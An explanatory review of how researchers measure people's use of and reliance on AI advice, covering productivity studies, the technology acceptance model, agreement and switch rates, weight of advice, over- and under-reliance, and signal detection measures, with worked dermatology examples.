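AI tools have improved a great deal since then, and the slowdown no longer holds. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million recorded work events at 718 firms and found that both AI coding assistants and the more autonomous AI agents raised coding productivity. Whether people still overestimate the benefit is a separate question that has become harder to answer.

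METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR regards this as very weak evidence because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The experiment therefore missed the people and tasks for which AI probably helped most, so the true benefit was likely larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged participation.

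METR later tried a design in which everyone works with AI, so enthusiasts have less reason to stay away. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to speed up a program for training AI models, using one of two AI models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older one, Opus 4.6, achieved in eight. But this design can only show how much better one model is than another, so it can't test someone's claim that AI doubled her output, which compares working with AI to working without it.

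In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more their work was worth with it (value). The median answer was 3 times for speed but between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. The two differ because AI leads people to do things they would not otherwise have bothered with. In METR's example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but does not matter much to the project. She could accurately report a large gain in speed and a small gain in value.

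The same problem affects estimates from logs. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used records of seven staff members' work with an AI agent to estimate that the agent made them 1.5 to 13 times faster on the tasks they gave it. Its author believes their true productivity gain was substantially lower.

The survey also gives reasons to doubt the largest answers. Seven people put the value of their work at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could check public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have been better calibrated, or they may have overcorrected because of that trial.

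Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, set a self-report beside an estimate from output. Staff at the AI company Anthropic reported a median fourfold gain in output, while the company recorded eight times as much code per contributor per day as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives

$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

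where $U$ is the gain in the researcher's total output, $M$ is the growth in code and $\beta$ is the share of time that went into coding. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most. If AI also writes about 1.8 times as many lines for the same job, his models give a figure close to 2. The staff may well have exaggerated, but the comparison doesn't prove it, since they could have counted help with reading, planning and writing, which Kwa's estimate leaves out.

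People may correctly report that AI saves them time, but their team may not save time overall if colleagues spend longer checking their work. Chen and Stratton found that gains in coding did not fully carry over to finished software, because colleagues spent longer reviewing the code and asked for more revisions. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes records from 22,000 developers in which individual gains persisted, but review times and bugs per developer grew several times faster.

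Changes in reported usefulness are also hard to interpret. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), the share of developers who told the software company Atlassian that AI saved them ten or more hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in a year. Over roughly the same period, the median worker in METR's survey thought the value gained from AI had risen from 1.3 to 2 times. The samples and questions differ, and people who are used to AI may no longer count the hours it saves. The tools improved during that year, so the drop in Atlassian's figure cannot simply reflect their capabilities.

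Reports of usefulness are good evidence of how people feel about a tool and which tasks they think it helps with, so managers can reasonably use them to decide where to run a trial. They are poor evidence of the size of the benefit. METR knew of only one study, its own, that had collected both survey and experimental results from the same people, and the participants were wrong about the direction of the effect.

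### From intention to use

People may still use a tool because they believe it is useful, whether or not they are right. This is the central idea of the technology acceptance model, which the information-systems researcher Fred Davis published in 1989. The model starts with perceived usefulness, the belief that a system would improve one's performance at work, and perceived ease of use, the belief that using it would take little effort. Together, these beliefs shape people's attitude towards using the system, which shapes their intention to use it and then their behaviour. Davis took this sequence from Ajzen and Fishbein, as Lee and See later did.

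In this model, a system's actual performance affects use only through people's beliefs about it. The model therefore predicts that METR's developers, who thought AI had made them faster, would keep using it. After the trial, 69% of them continued with Cursor, the AI code editor most had used. Becker and colleagues doubt that the developers continued only because they misjudged their speed, and suggest that they were getting something else of value from Cursor. Ease of use is an obvious candidate.

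Intentions often fail to become behaviour, though. In 2006 Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled experiments that had changed people's intentions, and found that a medium-to-large change in intention produced only a small-to-medium change in behaviour. Their analysis covered behaviour in general, not technology use specifically. Mark Turner and colleagues reviewed studies of the technology acceptance model in 2010 and found that intention was likely to correlate with actual use, while perceived usefulness and ease of use were less likely to. Researchers who want to forecast adoption should therefore ask about intention directly.

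Testing whether intention predicts use requires a record of actual use, and self-reports are a poor substitute. In a 2021 meta-analysis of phone and other digital media use, Douglas Parry and colleagues found that self-reported and logged use correlated at only about 0.38. A strong link between intention and self-reported use may partly reflect people's desire to be consistent.

Researchers can also learn things from logs of AI use that they would miss by asking only about intention. *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists had sent to ChatGPT. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. In the logs, reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages, and scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about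 a third of their requests. These findings are compatible, since faster reading could speed up discovery, but someone who saw only the survey results might imagine a rather different kind of use.

There is little point in asking people whether they intend to use AI when almost all of them already do. Alkhamees, Alfageeh and colleagues (2026) found that 98% of the computer science students they surveyed in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan had tried it, though their trust in it was moderate. It is more informative to measure what people would give up to keep it. The median worker in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary for a month's access. The question was hypothetical, and METR suggests repeating it with a real chance that participants lose their access. The developers who turned down paid work because they might have to do it without AI made a real choice of this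 kind, which is better evidence that they valued the tools than a rating would be.

Researchers can't tell what someone does with each of a tool's answers from her intention to use it, or even from a log of her opening it every day. The developers in METR's trial accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's code suggestions, and most of them kept using it.

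## Measuring reliance: agreement, switching and weight of advice

To learn what people do with each of a system's answers, researchers need a record of individual decisions. The simplest measure they can compute from it is the agreement rate:

$$\text{agreement rate} = \frac{\text{final decisions that match the advice}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

In a two-step workflow, where people answer alone before they see the advice, researchers can also compute a switch rate. It leaves out the cases in which the person and the AI gave the same answer from the start:

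$$\text{switch rate} = \frac{\text{decisions changed to match the advice}}{\text{cases where the first decision differed from the advice}}$$

Among the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported agreement and eight reported switching, often together.

### One hundred decisions

Suppose a dermatologist classifies 100 moles as benign or malignant. After classifying each one, she sees an AI's answer and can change her own. The table groups the moles by whether her first answer and the AI's answer were correct.

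| Right at first | Moles | She switches to the AI's answer | Final answers that match the AI's | Final answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | – | 50 | 50 |
| Only the AI | 30 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Only the dermatologist | 10 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Neither | 10 | – | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 22 | 82 | 74 |

With only two possible answers, she and the AI must agree whenever both are wrong. They therefore disagree at first on 40 moles, and she switches to the AI's answer on 22 of these, a switch rate of 55%. Her agreement rate is 82%. She gets 74 moles right in the end, compared with 60 on her own and 80 for the AI.

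Now suppose a colleague's first answers match the AI's on 80 of the 100 moles, and he switches on only 2 of the other 20. His agreement rate is also 82%, but his switch rate is 10%. The AI changed her mind much more often than his, but the agreement rate does not show this because it combines the AI's influence with how similar the person's first answers were to the AI's.

A short formula connects the two rates. Let $m$ be the match rate, the share of first answers that already match the advice, and let $s$ be the switch rate. If nobody abandons an answer that the AI shares, the agreement rate is

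$$A = m + (1-m)s$$

This gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.82 for her and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.82 for him. The assumption seems safe, since *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) found that people changed an answer the AI agreed with in only 0.68% of cases. But if a researcher knows only that someone agreed with an AI 82% of the time, the switch rate could be anything from 0% to 82%.

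Similarity can also affect trust itself. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), participants who got no feedback on their answers based their trust in advisers mainly on how often the advisers agreed with them, and much less on how often the advisers were right. The colleague might therefore come to trust the AI a great deal because it keeps agreeing with him, but have few chances to show that trust by switching.

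One problem with the switch rate is that researchers use different denominators. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) describes switching as the percentage of trials in which a participant decided to use the AI's prediction, and calls it a stricter measure than agreement. The dermatologist's rate would be 22% if counted over all trials, not 55%. Another problem is that when a task has more than two possible answers, a person may abandon her first answer for a third one that the AI never suggested, and researchers have to decide whether to count that as a switch.

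The cases that enter the switch rate also differ from person to person. The dermatologist's 40 disagreements probably include many moles she was unsure about, while her colleague's 20 may be ones where he had a firm reason to differ. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles with an AI, rating their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing its answer. With each extra point of confidence, the odds that they would adopt a conflicting answer fell by about 42%. Someone with a low switch rate may therefore distrust the AI, or may just have been confident in the cases where she and the AI disagreed.

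Recording a first answer lets researchers see which part of an AI's output had an effect. Cohen and colleagues asked participants for an answer before any help, again after showing the AI's prediction, and again after showing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the prediction and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, with the explanation, though the explanation made participants more confident. With only final answers, the researchers could not have separated the prediction's effect from the explanation's.

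### Agreement, switching and trust in the same people

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) compared agreement, switching and self-reported trust in one experiment, and also compared the two workflows. The analysis covered 298 people, who were asked to imagine working in a university's student support office. Each participant saw the records of 15 real students, including grades, exams passed and unpaid fees, and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. An AI system also made predictions, and was right about 11 of the 15 students (73%) because the researchers had planted four errors.

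The researchers randomly assigned participants to a one-step or two-step workflow and to AI predictions with or without an explanation. Participants did not learn during the task whether their decisions were correct. At the end, they completed a shortened version of Madsen and Gregor's trust questionnaire.

Average trust was 3.22 on a five-point scale, slightly above neutral. Participants agreed with the AI in 73.3% of cases, and those in the two-step workflow switched in 34.7% of the cases where they had first disagreed. By the formula above, these averages imply that roughly 60% of first answers already matched the AI's, so most of the agreement would have occurred without the AI's advice.

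Agreement and switching correlated at 0.70, while trust correlated with each of them at only 0.25. Spillner and colleagues conclude that reported trust and reliance are related but distinct, and that researchers should measure both. The conclusion is reasonable, but both correlations are somewhat misleading. The 0.70 is partly a result of how the measures are defined, since every switch also counts as an agreement.

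The 0.25, on the other hand, may be too low, because measures based on so few decisions are noisy. Each switch rate is based on about six disagreements. If everyone had the same 73% chance of agreeing on each of 15 cases, luck alone would give their agreement rates a standard deviation of about 0.11, and the actual standard deviation was 0.125. Luck had a smaller effect than this calculation assumes, because some students' records were easier to judge than others. Still, an agreement rate from 15 decisions is a poor measure of how people differ, and no questionnaire could correlate strongly with it.

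### Does asking for a first answer change the result?

Spillner and colleagues found that participants in the two-step workflow, who had to decide first, had about 1.6 times the odds of ending up with the AI's answer when it was wrong. They had expected that deciding first might make people less likely to accept wrong advice. Overall agreement was also slightly higher in the two-step workflow, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

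The researchers suggest that people who had already put time into a case were more open to the AI's advice. Another explanation is possible, because their measure of over-reliance counts every final answer that matches wrong advice, even when the person had already made the same mistake alone. People who commit to a wrong answer and then see the AI confirm it have little reason to reconsider, whereas those who see the record and the advice together have not yet committed to an answer. The two-step workflow could therefore make people more likely to keep their own wrong answers without making them more willing to follow the AI. The result also depends on only four students' records, since the AI made the same mistakes for everyone.

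Most earlier evidence, including the experiment with veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?*, suggests that deciding first makes people less reliant. Spillner and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, in which people over-relied less when the design made them think before accepting advice. One of these designs asked for a first answer. But Buçinca's team compared them with a one-step design that included explanations, so the workflow may not account for the whole difference.

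Giving a first answer probably makes people more resistant to advice. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes one reason, anchoring, in which people stay too close to their first estimate and give the advice too little thought. Another reason is that people know why they chose their own answer but often don't know the adviser's reasons. Information that comes before the advice may have a similar effect, even if nobody records a decision. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries of customer reviews, found that the summaries influenced opinions most when people saw them first, and often changed nothing when people had already read the reviews.

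These findings may be compatible with Spillner's if the effect of a first attempt depends on how sure it leaves people. A radiologist who has read a scan usually has a definite view, which she then defends. A layperson who has puzzled over a Portuguese student's grades may feel less sure and welcome help. Cohen's result on confidence fits this idea, but none of these studies tested it directly. A test would need to measure how sure people are after a first attempt and compare their later decisions with those of people who saw the advice immediately.

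In Spillner and colleagues' study, the effect of explanations on trust also depended on the workflow. People who saw explanations reported more trust than those who did not in the two-step workflow (3.34 against 3.20), but less in the one-step workflow (3.09 against 3.25). The result from either workflow would have been wrong for the other, which could explain some of the conflicting results on whether explanations increase trust.

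Researchers can observe switching only if they ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice. But if a hospital plans to show its radiologists the AI's findings immediately, a switch rate from this two-step experiment describes a workflow those radiologists won't use. Spillner and colleagues suggest using the two-step workflow early on to learn where people's intuitions differ from the AI's advice, and then evaluating the system in the workflow its users will have.

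A control group offers a partial way out. Suppose that one group of dermatologists judges the 100 moles without help and matches the AI on 60%, while another group sees the advice immediately and agrees with it on 82%. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

$$s = \frac{A-m}{1-m} = \frac{0.82-0.60}{1-0.60} = 0.55$$

This method estimates how often the advice changed people's answers without requiring anyone to commit to an answer first. It works only at the group level, so researchers cannot use it to tell who changed their mind or about which mole. Researchers who need to know that can collect the unaided answers weeks in advance, as Rosbach's team did with its pathologists. However, people may still remember some cases, or judge them differently on another day for reasons unrelated to the advice.

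### Weight of advice

Agreement and switching suit decisions with a few possible answers. When the answer is a number, people often move only part of the way towards the advice, and researchers measure how far they go with the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. If one of Küper's dermatologists changed her rating from 70 to 73 after seeing the AI's rating of 83, her weight would be 3/13, or 0.23. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis inverts this fraction, which would give her a weight of 4.3.

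People usually give advice less weight than their own opinion. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, participants moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested the advice would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. Bailey and colleagues consider 50% a rational weight, because the average of two independent estimates is usually more accurate than one alone. That weight makes sense when the adviser and the person are about equally accurate, but if an AI is much more accurate than its user, the best weight is closer to 100%.

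The weight of advice is easy to interpret when the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice. It is harder to interpret in other cases, as the table shows for a dermatologist whose first estimate is always 70.

| Advice | Final estimate | Weight of advice | What she did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 73 | 0.23 | Moved part of the way |
| 83 | 90 | 1.54 | Overshot the advice |
| 83 | 60 | −0.77 | Moved away from the advice |
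| 71 | 73 | 3.00 | Overshot advice that was very close |
| 70 | 70 | Undefined | Kept an estimate equal to the advice |

If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero. Researchers cannot tell whether the person kept her own estimate or accepted the AI's, so they drop such cases. These are usually rare: 0.67% of estimates in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* and 2.33% in *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of patients with schizophrenia. But dropping them can systematically exclude one kind of case. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* used the correct answers as advice, so the 16 trials dropped for this reason were exactly those in which participants' first estimates were correct. With skilled users and an accurate AI, the excluded share could be much larger.

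Researchers treat overshooting in different ways. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* reports that it occurs in about 6% of cases in the literature, and follows the common practice of counting any weight above 1 as 1. *Vigilant conservatism* excludes the 3% of cases in which the final estimate fell outside the range. The choice makes little difference when such cases are rare.

In an experiment reported in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024), 89 people estimated the proportions of blue and orange in a display by clicking on a scale, saw a machine's recommendation and responded again. The weight of advice was below 0 or above 1 in 26% of cases. Many of these weights probably came from imprecise clicks. When the advice is very close to the first estimate, someone who means to repeat that estimate but clicks slightly to one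 side can get a weight of 3 or −2.

When Love and colleagues replaced values outside the range of 0 to 1 with 0 or 1, their graph showed peaks at both ends, as if people often completely ignored or completely adopted the advice. The peaks disappeared when they plotted the original values. An earlier study by Jack Soll and Richard Larrick had found similar peaks, but only 4.6% of its values fell outside the range, so those peaks were probably mostly real.

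Moving away from the advice should give a negative weight. But some researchers define the measure with absolute values, which hide the direction of movement. The dermatologist who went from 70 to 60 after seeing the AI's estimate of 83 would then score 0.77, the same as someone who had moved most of the way towards it. Absolute values are safe only if researchers first check for estimates that moved away from the advice.

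Different behaviors can produce the same average weight of advice. Soll and Larrick pointed out that a mean of 0.3 could come from someone who always moves 30% of the way toward the advice, or from someone who adopts it completely 30% of the time and otherwise ignores it. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) deals with this by separately measuring how often people revise their answer and how far they move when they do. In three of its four tasks, people revised more often after advice from AI, but in the fourth, detecting sarcasm, they revised more often after advice from humans.

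The method of averaging can also change which source of advice appears to have more weight. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people played city managers who forecast quantities such as the number of grant applications, with advice labelled "enterprise AI", "human expert" or another source. Averaging each person's weights and then averaging across people gave a weight of 0.38 for enterprise AI and 0.44 for the human expert. Fitting a single weight per label to all the forecasts together gave 0.65 for enterprise AI and 0.55 for the human expert.

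The order reverses because the fitted weight depends mostly on cases where the advice was far from the first forecast. If someone ignores advice that is 10 units away and moves 80 units towards advice that is 100 units away, her average weight is 0.4 but her fitted weight is 0.79. A ranking of advisers can therefore depend on whether the weight is averaged or fitted, which readers might easily miss. None of the differences between advisers was statistically reliable, so the experiment does not show which one people relied on more.

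Love and colleagues also prefer to fit a slope for each person. They plot the change in the person's estimate against the distance between the initial estimate and the advice, and the slope of the line gives the weight. Small distances then cause no problems, and no values need trimming. The slope changes with the quality of advice only if people respond to that quality, as Love's participants did. Even their trimmed average weights fell from 0.57 to 0.32 when the recommendations became less accurate, and recovered to 0.46 when accuracy returned.

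All these measures assume that people changed their estimates because of the advice, but they might have done so anyway when given a second chance to think. Love and colleagues checked for this by asking for a second response without a recommendation in 20% of trials. Few of the other experiments here had such a check, though it is easy to add.

### Handing over the decision

People can also rely on a system without seeing its answer first. The measure is then the delegation rate, the share of cases a person hands to the system out of those where they could choose. In some conditions of *Effect of Confidence and Explanation*, participants decided whether to use the AI's prediction without seeing it. They could see the AI's confidence, and delegated more often when it was high.

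Delegation avoids the problem of similar answers, because people who have not seen the AI's answer cannot choose it because it matches their own. Delegation therefore shows more clearly what they expect from the system, although, as with Miller's test of trust, they may also delegate because they doubt themselves. It also suits machines that act instead of advising. Patton gives the example of a self-driving car, where researchers can record how often drivers switch the system on and how often they let it steer and brake without correcting it.

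A person using a chatbot must decide to ask for advice before they can follow it. Liu and Sinchaisri measured this decision separately by making participants type a code within a time limit to see advice from a "personal AI". With a ten-character code, participants tried to get the advice in 42.8% of rounds when they had ten seconds and in 42.0% when they had eight, but they succeeded in only 29.7% and 19.6% of rounds. A researcher who counted only successful requests could conclude that interest in the AI had fallen by a third, when people had only run out of time to type. The averages also obscure large differences between participants, since 20 of the 69 never obtained the advice in ten opportunities and three obtained it every time.

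### Alarms and silence

An alarm gives advice even when it makes no sound, because silence suggests that nothing is wrong. Psychologists who study automation therefore split dependence into two behaviours, which Patton takes from work by Joachim Meyer. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance, in a narrower sense than elsewhere in this subject, means carrying on as normal when it is silent. Both rates count what the operator does, whether or not the alarm is right:

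$$\text{compliance} = \frac{\text{alarms acted on}}{\text{all alarms}} \qquad \text{reliance on silence} = \frac{\text{silent periods without action}}{\text{all silent periods}}$$

False alarms reduce compliance, so operators respond to alarms more slowly or not at all. When the system misses dangers, operators rely less on its silence and start checking for themselves.

A combined agreement rate can conceal how often a person ignores alarms. Suppose a patient monitor sounds during 20 of 100 periods. A nurse acts on 10 of the alarms and checks the patient in only one of the 80 silent periods. Her behaviour matches the monitor's signal 89% of the time, yet she ignores half of its alarms.

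In other experiments, participants can also infer the AI's advice when none is shown. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), participants chose between two answers and saw the AI's recommendation only if it differed from theirs. The researchers reasoned that they would learn almost nothing from showing advice that matched a person's answer, and in a trial run with ten students, nobody had changed an answer that the AI shared. But participants knew the rule, so they could infer that the AI agreed with them when no advice appeared. This may have made some of them more confident in a wrong answer, which a switch rate would not measure.

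## Over-reliance, under-reliance and appropriate reliance

The agreement rate, the switch rate and the weight of advice all rise when a person follows bad advice, so researchers also have to compare each decision with the correct answer to learn whether people follow the right advice. Researchers disagree about how to calculate rates of over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice). The dermatologist who judged 100 moles has an over-reliance rate of 70% by one published definition and 10% by another.

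### Eight combinations and three sets of labels

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis describe three views on how to label them. The table also shows how many of the dermatologist's moles fall into each combination.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Moles | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
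|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 12 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 18 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
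| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 50 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

Researchers who take the traditional view ignore the answer a person gave before seeing the advice. If the advice and the final answer are both wrong, they count the case as over-reliance, even if the person's first answer contained the same mistake. They can therefore measure reliance in a one-step workflow, where people answer only once, such as the one Choudhury's nurses used.

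In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) object that traditional measures cannot distinguish people who judged the advice well from people who happened to agree with it. They also see an ethical difference between an AI whose advice leads a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis and an AI that repeats a mistake the doctor had already made. Their view of appropriate reliance therefore covers only the four combinations in which the person's first answer differs from the advice. When the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all the same, they argue that it is impossible to tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. When a person abandons a first answer that matched the advice, they regard this as a kind of collaboration rather than reliance.

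The dominance view comes from *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), which studies how much an AI influences human judgement and illustrates its methods with four medical case studies. The paper divides this influence into harmful automation bias and helpful algorithm appreciation. The AI changed the dermatologist's answer on 22 moles, 18 times for the better (algorithm appreciation) and 4 times for the worse (automation bias). The difference of 14 equals her improvement from 60 correct answers to 74.

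The dominance labels are confusing, though, because "over-reliance" covers any switch to the AI's answer. A dermatologist who corrects a mistake thanks to the AI shows "beneficial over-reliance", which most other researchers would call appropriate reliance. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on measuring influence, reports that the AI influenced decisions about X-rays most, while people reading MRI scans held firmly to their first answers, a difference that agreement scores had not shown.

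### Four rates and their denominators

The traditional view leads to two rates:

$$\text{over-reliance rate} = \frac{\text{wrong advice accepted}}{\text{all wrong advice}} = \frac{14}{20} = 70\%$$

$$\text{under-reliance rate} = \frac{\text{right advice rejected}}{\text{all right advice}} = \frac{12}{80} = 15\%$$

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two other measures. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the AI's answer when her first answer was wrong and the AI's is right. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her first answer when it was right and the AI's is wrong.

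$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switches to right advice}}{\text{first answer wrong, advice right}} = \frac{18}{30} = 0.60$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{first answer right, advice wrong}} = \frac{6}{10} = 0.60$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will reach this in practice, because some of an AI's errors follow no pattern users could recognise. They set no minimum for either score, and reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for people who do better with the AI than either could do alone. The dermatologist does not meet this standard, with 74 correct answers when using the AI, compared with 80 for the AI alone.

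By the traditional rates, she seems reckless, because she accepts 70% of the AI's mistakes and rejects only 15% of its good advice. By the relative measures, her reliance is moderate and balanced. She wrongly gives in to the AI and wrongly resists it at the same rate, in 40% of the cases where each error is possible.

The gap comes from moles on which she and the AI agreed from the start. On 10 of the 14 moles where she "accepted" wrong advice, she had already given the wrong answer herself. If $q$ is the share of wrong advice that repeats the person's own mistake, and she never drops an answer the AI shares, then

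$$\text{over-reliance rate} = q + (1-q)(1-\text{relative self-reliance})$$

Her over-reliance rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, or 70%. If she had kept all her correct answers, it would still be 50%. If she had shared only 2 of the AI's 20 mistakes and resisted wrong advice at the same rate, it would be 46%. The over-reliance rate can therefore fall without any change in how a person treats advice, because she got better at the task or because the developers trained an AI that makes different mistakes.

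Her under-reliance rate is also low because it includes moles she had already judged correctly. She had the right answer on 50 of the 80 moles where the AI was right, so she had no reason to reject its advice on those. On the other 30, where the AI could have corrected her, she rejected its advice 12 times.

Each pair of rates suits a different purpose. A hospital that employs the dermatologist to catch the AI's errors needs to know that she misses 14 out of 20. It makes no difference to the patients whether the AI persuaded her or she was already mistaken. A designer who wants to know whether people are misled by how the AI presents its answers should look at relative self-reliance, because 10 of those 14 errors would have happened anyway.

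### Discrimination and willingness to accept

Whichever pair of rates researchers use, they have to read the two together. A person can avoid under-reliance entirely by accepting all advice, or over-reliance by rejecting it all, without judging any of it. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology for this kind of problem, separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it to study people whose job is to spot an AI's errors, including inaccurate and unfair outputs.

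The theory rests on a simple model. Each piece of advice strikes the person as more or less convincing. Right advice is more convincing on average, but impressions vary, so those from right and wrong advice form two overlapping bell curves. She accepts whatever is more convincing than some threshold. Her sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations, and her bias, $c$, is the distance of her threshold from the point midway between them. Researchers estimate both from the hit rate $H$, the share of right advice she accepts, and the false-alarm rate $F$, the share of wrong advice she accepts:

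$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, where 50% becomes 0. The dermatologist's hit rate is 0.85 and her false-alarm rate is 0.70, which gives

$$d' = 1.036 - 0.524 \approx 0.51 \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(1.036 + 0.524) = -0.78$$

A sensitivity of 0 would mean that she could not tell right advice from wrong. At 0.51, if she saw one right and one wrong recommendation side by side, she would pick out the right one about 64% of the time, against 50% for a coin. The negative bias means that she leans strongly towards accepting. (Langer and colleagues treat the AI's error as the signal to detect. This reverses the sign of the bias but leaves the sensitivity unchanged.)

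Suppose that her sensitivity stays at 0.51 and only her threshold moves:

| Threshold | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct final answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 60% | 40% | 60 |
| Her own | 85% | 70% | 74 |
| Lower | 95% | 87% | 79 |

Anything that makes her accept the AI's advice more readily will improve her accuracy, because this AI is usually right. A researcher who saw only the last column might conclude that she had learned to judge the advice, while one who saw only her over-reliance rate would conclude that she had got worse.

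*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a November 2026 experiment, tested AI advice that draws on more than one type of data. Explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the experiment found no evidence that explanations affected acceptance of right advice differently from acceptance of wrong advice. The researchers warn against taking the higher score as a sign that people were better at telling right advice from wrong.

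Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only which features had influenced the AI, and lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. This pattern would fit examples mostly making people more willing to switch to the AI's answer, but the two comparisons use different groups and the confidence intervals are wide.

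In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people, one of whom they later excluded, to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then showed them an AI's answer and let them revise. About half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI. Without highlights, relative AI reliance averaged 29.6% and relative self-reliance 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues take the second figure to mean that people were largely able to recognise wrong advice. But people rejected right advice almost as often, 70.4% of the time, and their sensitivity, calculated from these averages, is about 0.04. They usually kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong, which explains the high self-reliance.

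With highlights, relative AI reliance rose to 38.9% while relative self-reliance fell to 69.5%, a drop that was not significant. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people cannot simply have been switching more often, since relative self-reliance would then have fallen significantly too. They may be right, as sensitivity rises to about 0.23 on these figures. However, the important comparison is between the increases in acceptance of right and wrong advice. Acceptance of right advice rose by 6.9 percentage points more, but the standard error implied by their tests is roughly 6 points if people's two scores vary independently. The result is compatible with both better discrimination and a general increase in willingness to switch.

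### Whose bias, and over which cases?

The dermatologist's strong bias towards accepting the AI's advice depends on counting all 100 moles. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) apply the same formulas only to cases where the first answer and the advice differ. Her hit rate is then her relative AI reliance (0.60), and her false-alarm rate is 1 minus her relative self-reliance (1 − 0.60 = 0.40). Her sensitivity is still about 0.51, but her bias is exactly 0. In these cases she is as ready to reject the AI's advice as to follow it. The bias in the full count came from the 60 moles on which her first answer already matched the AI's.

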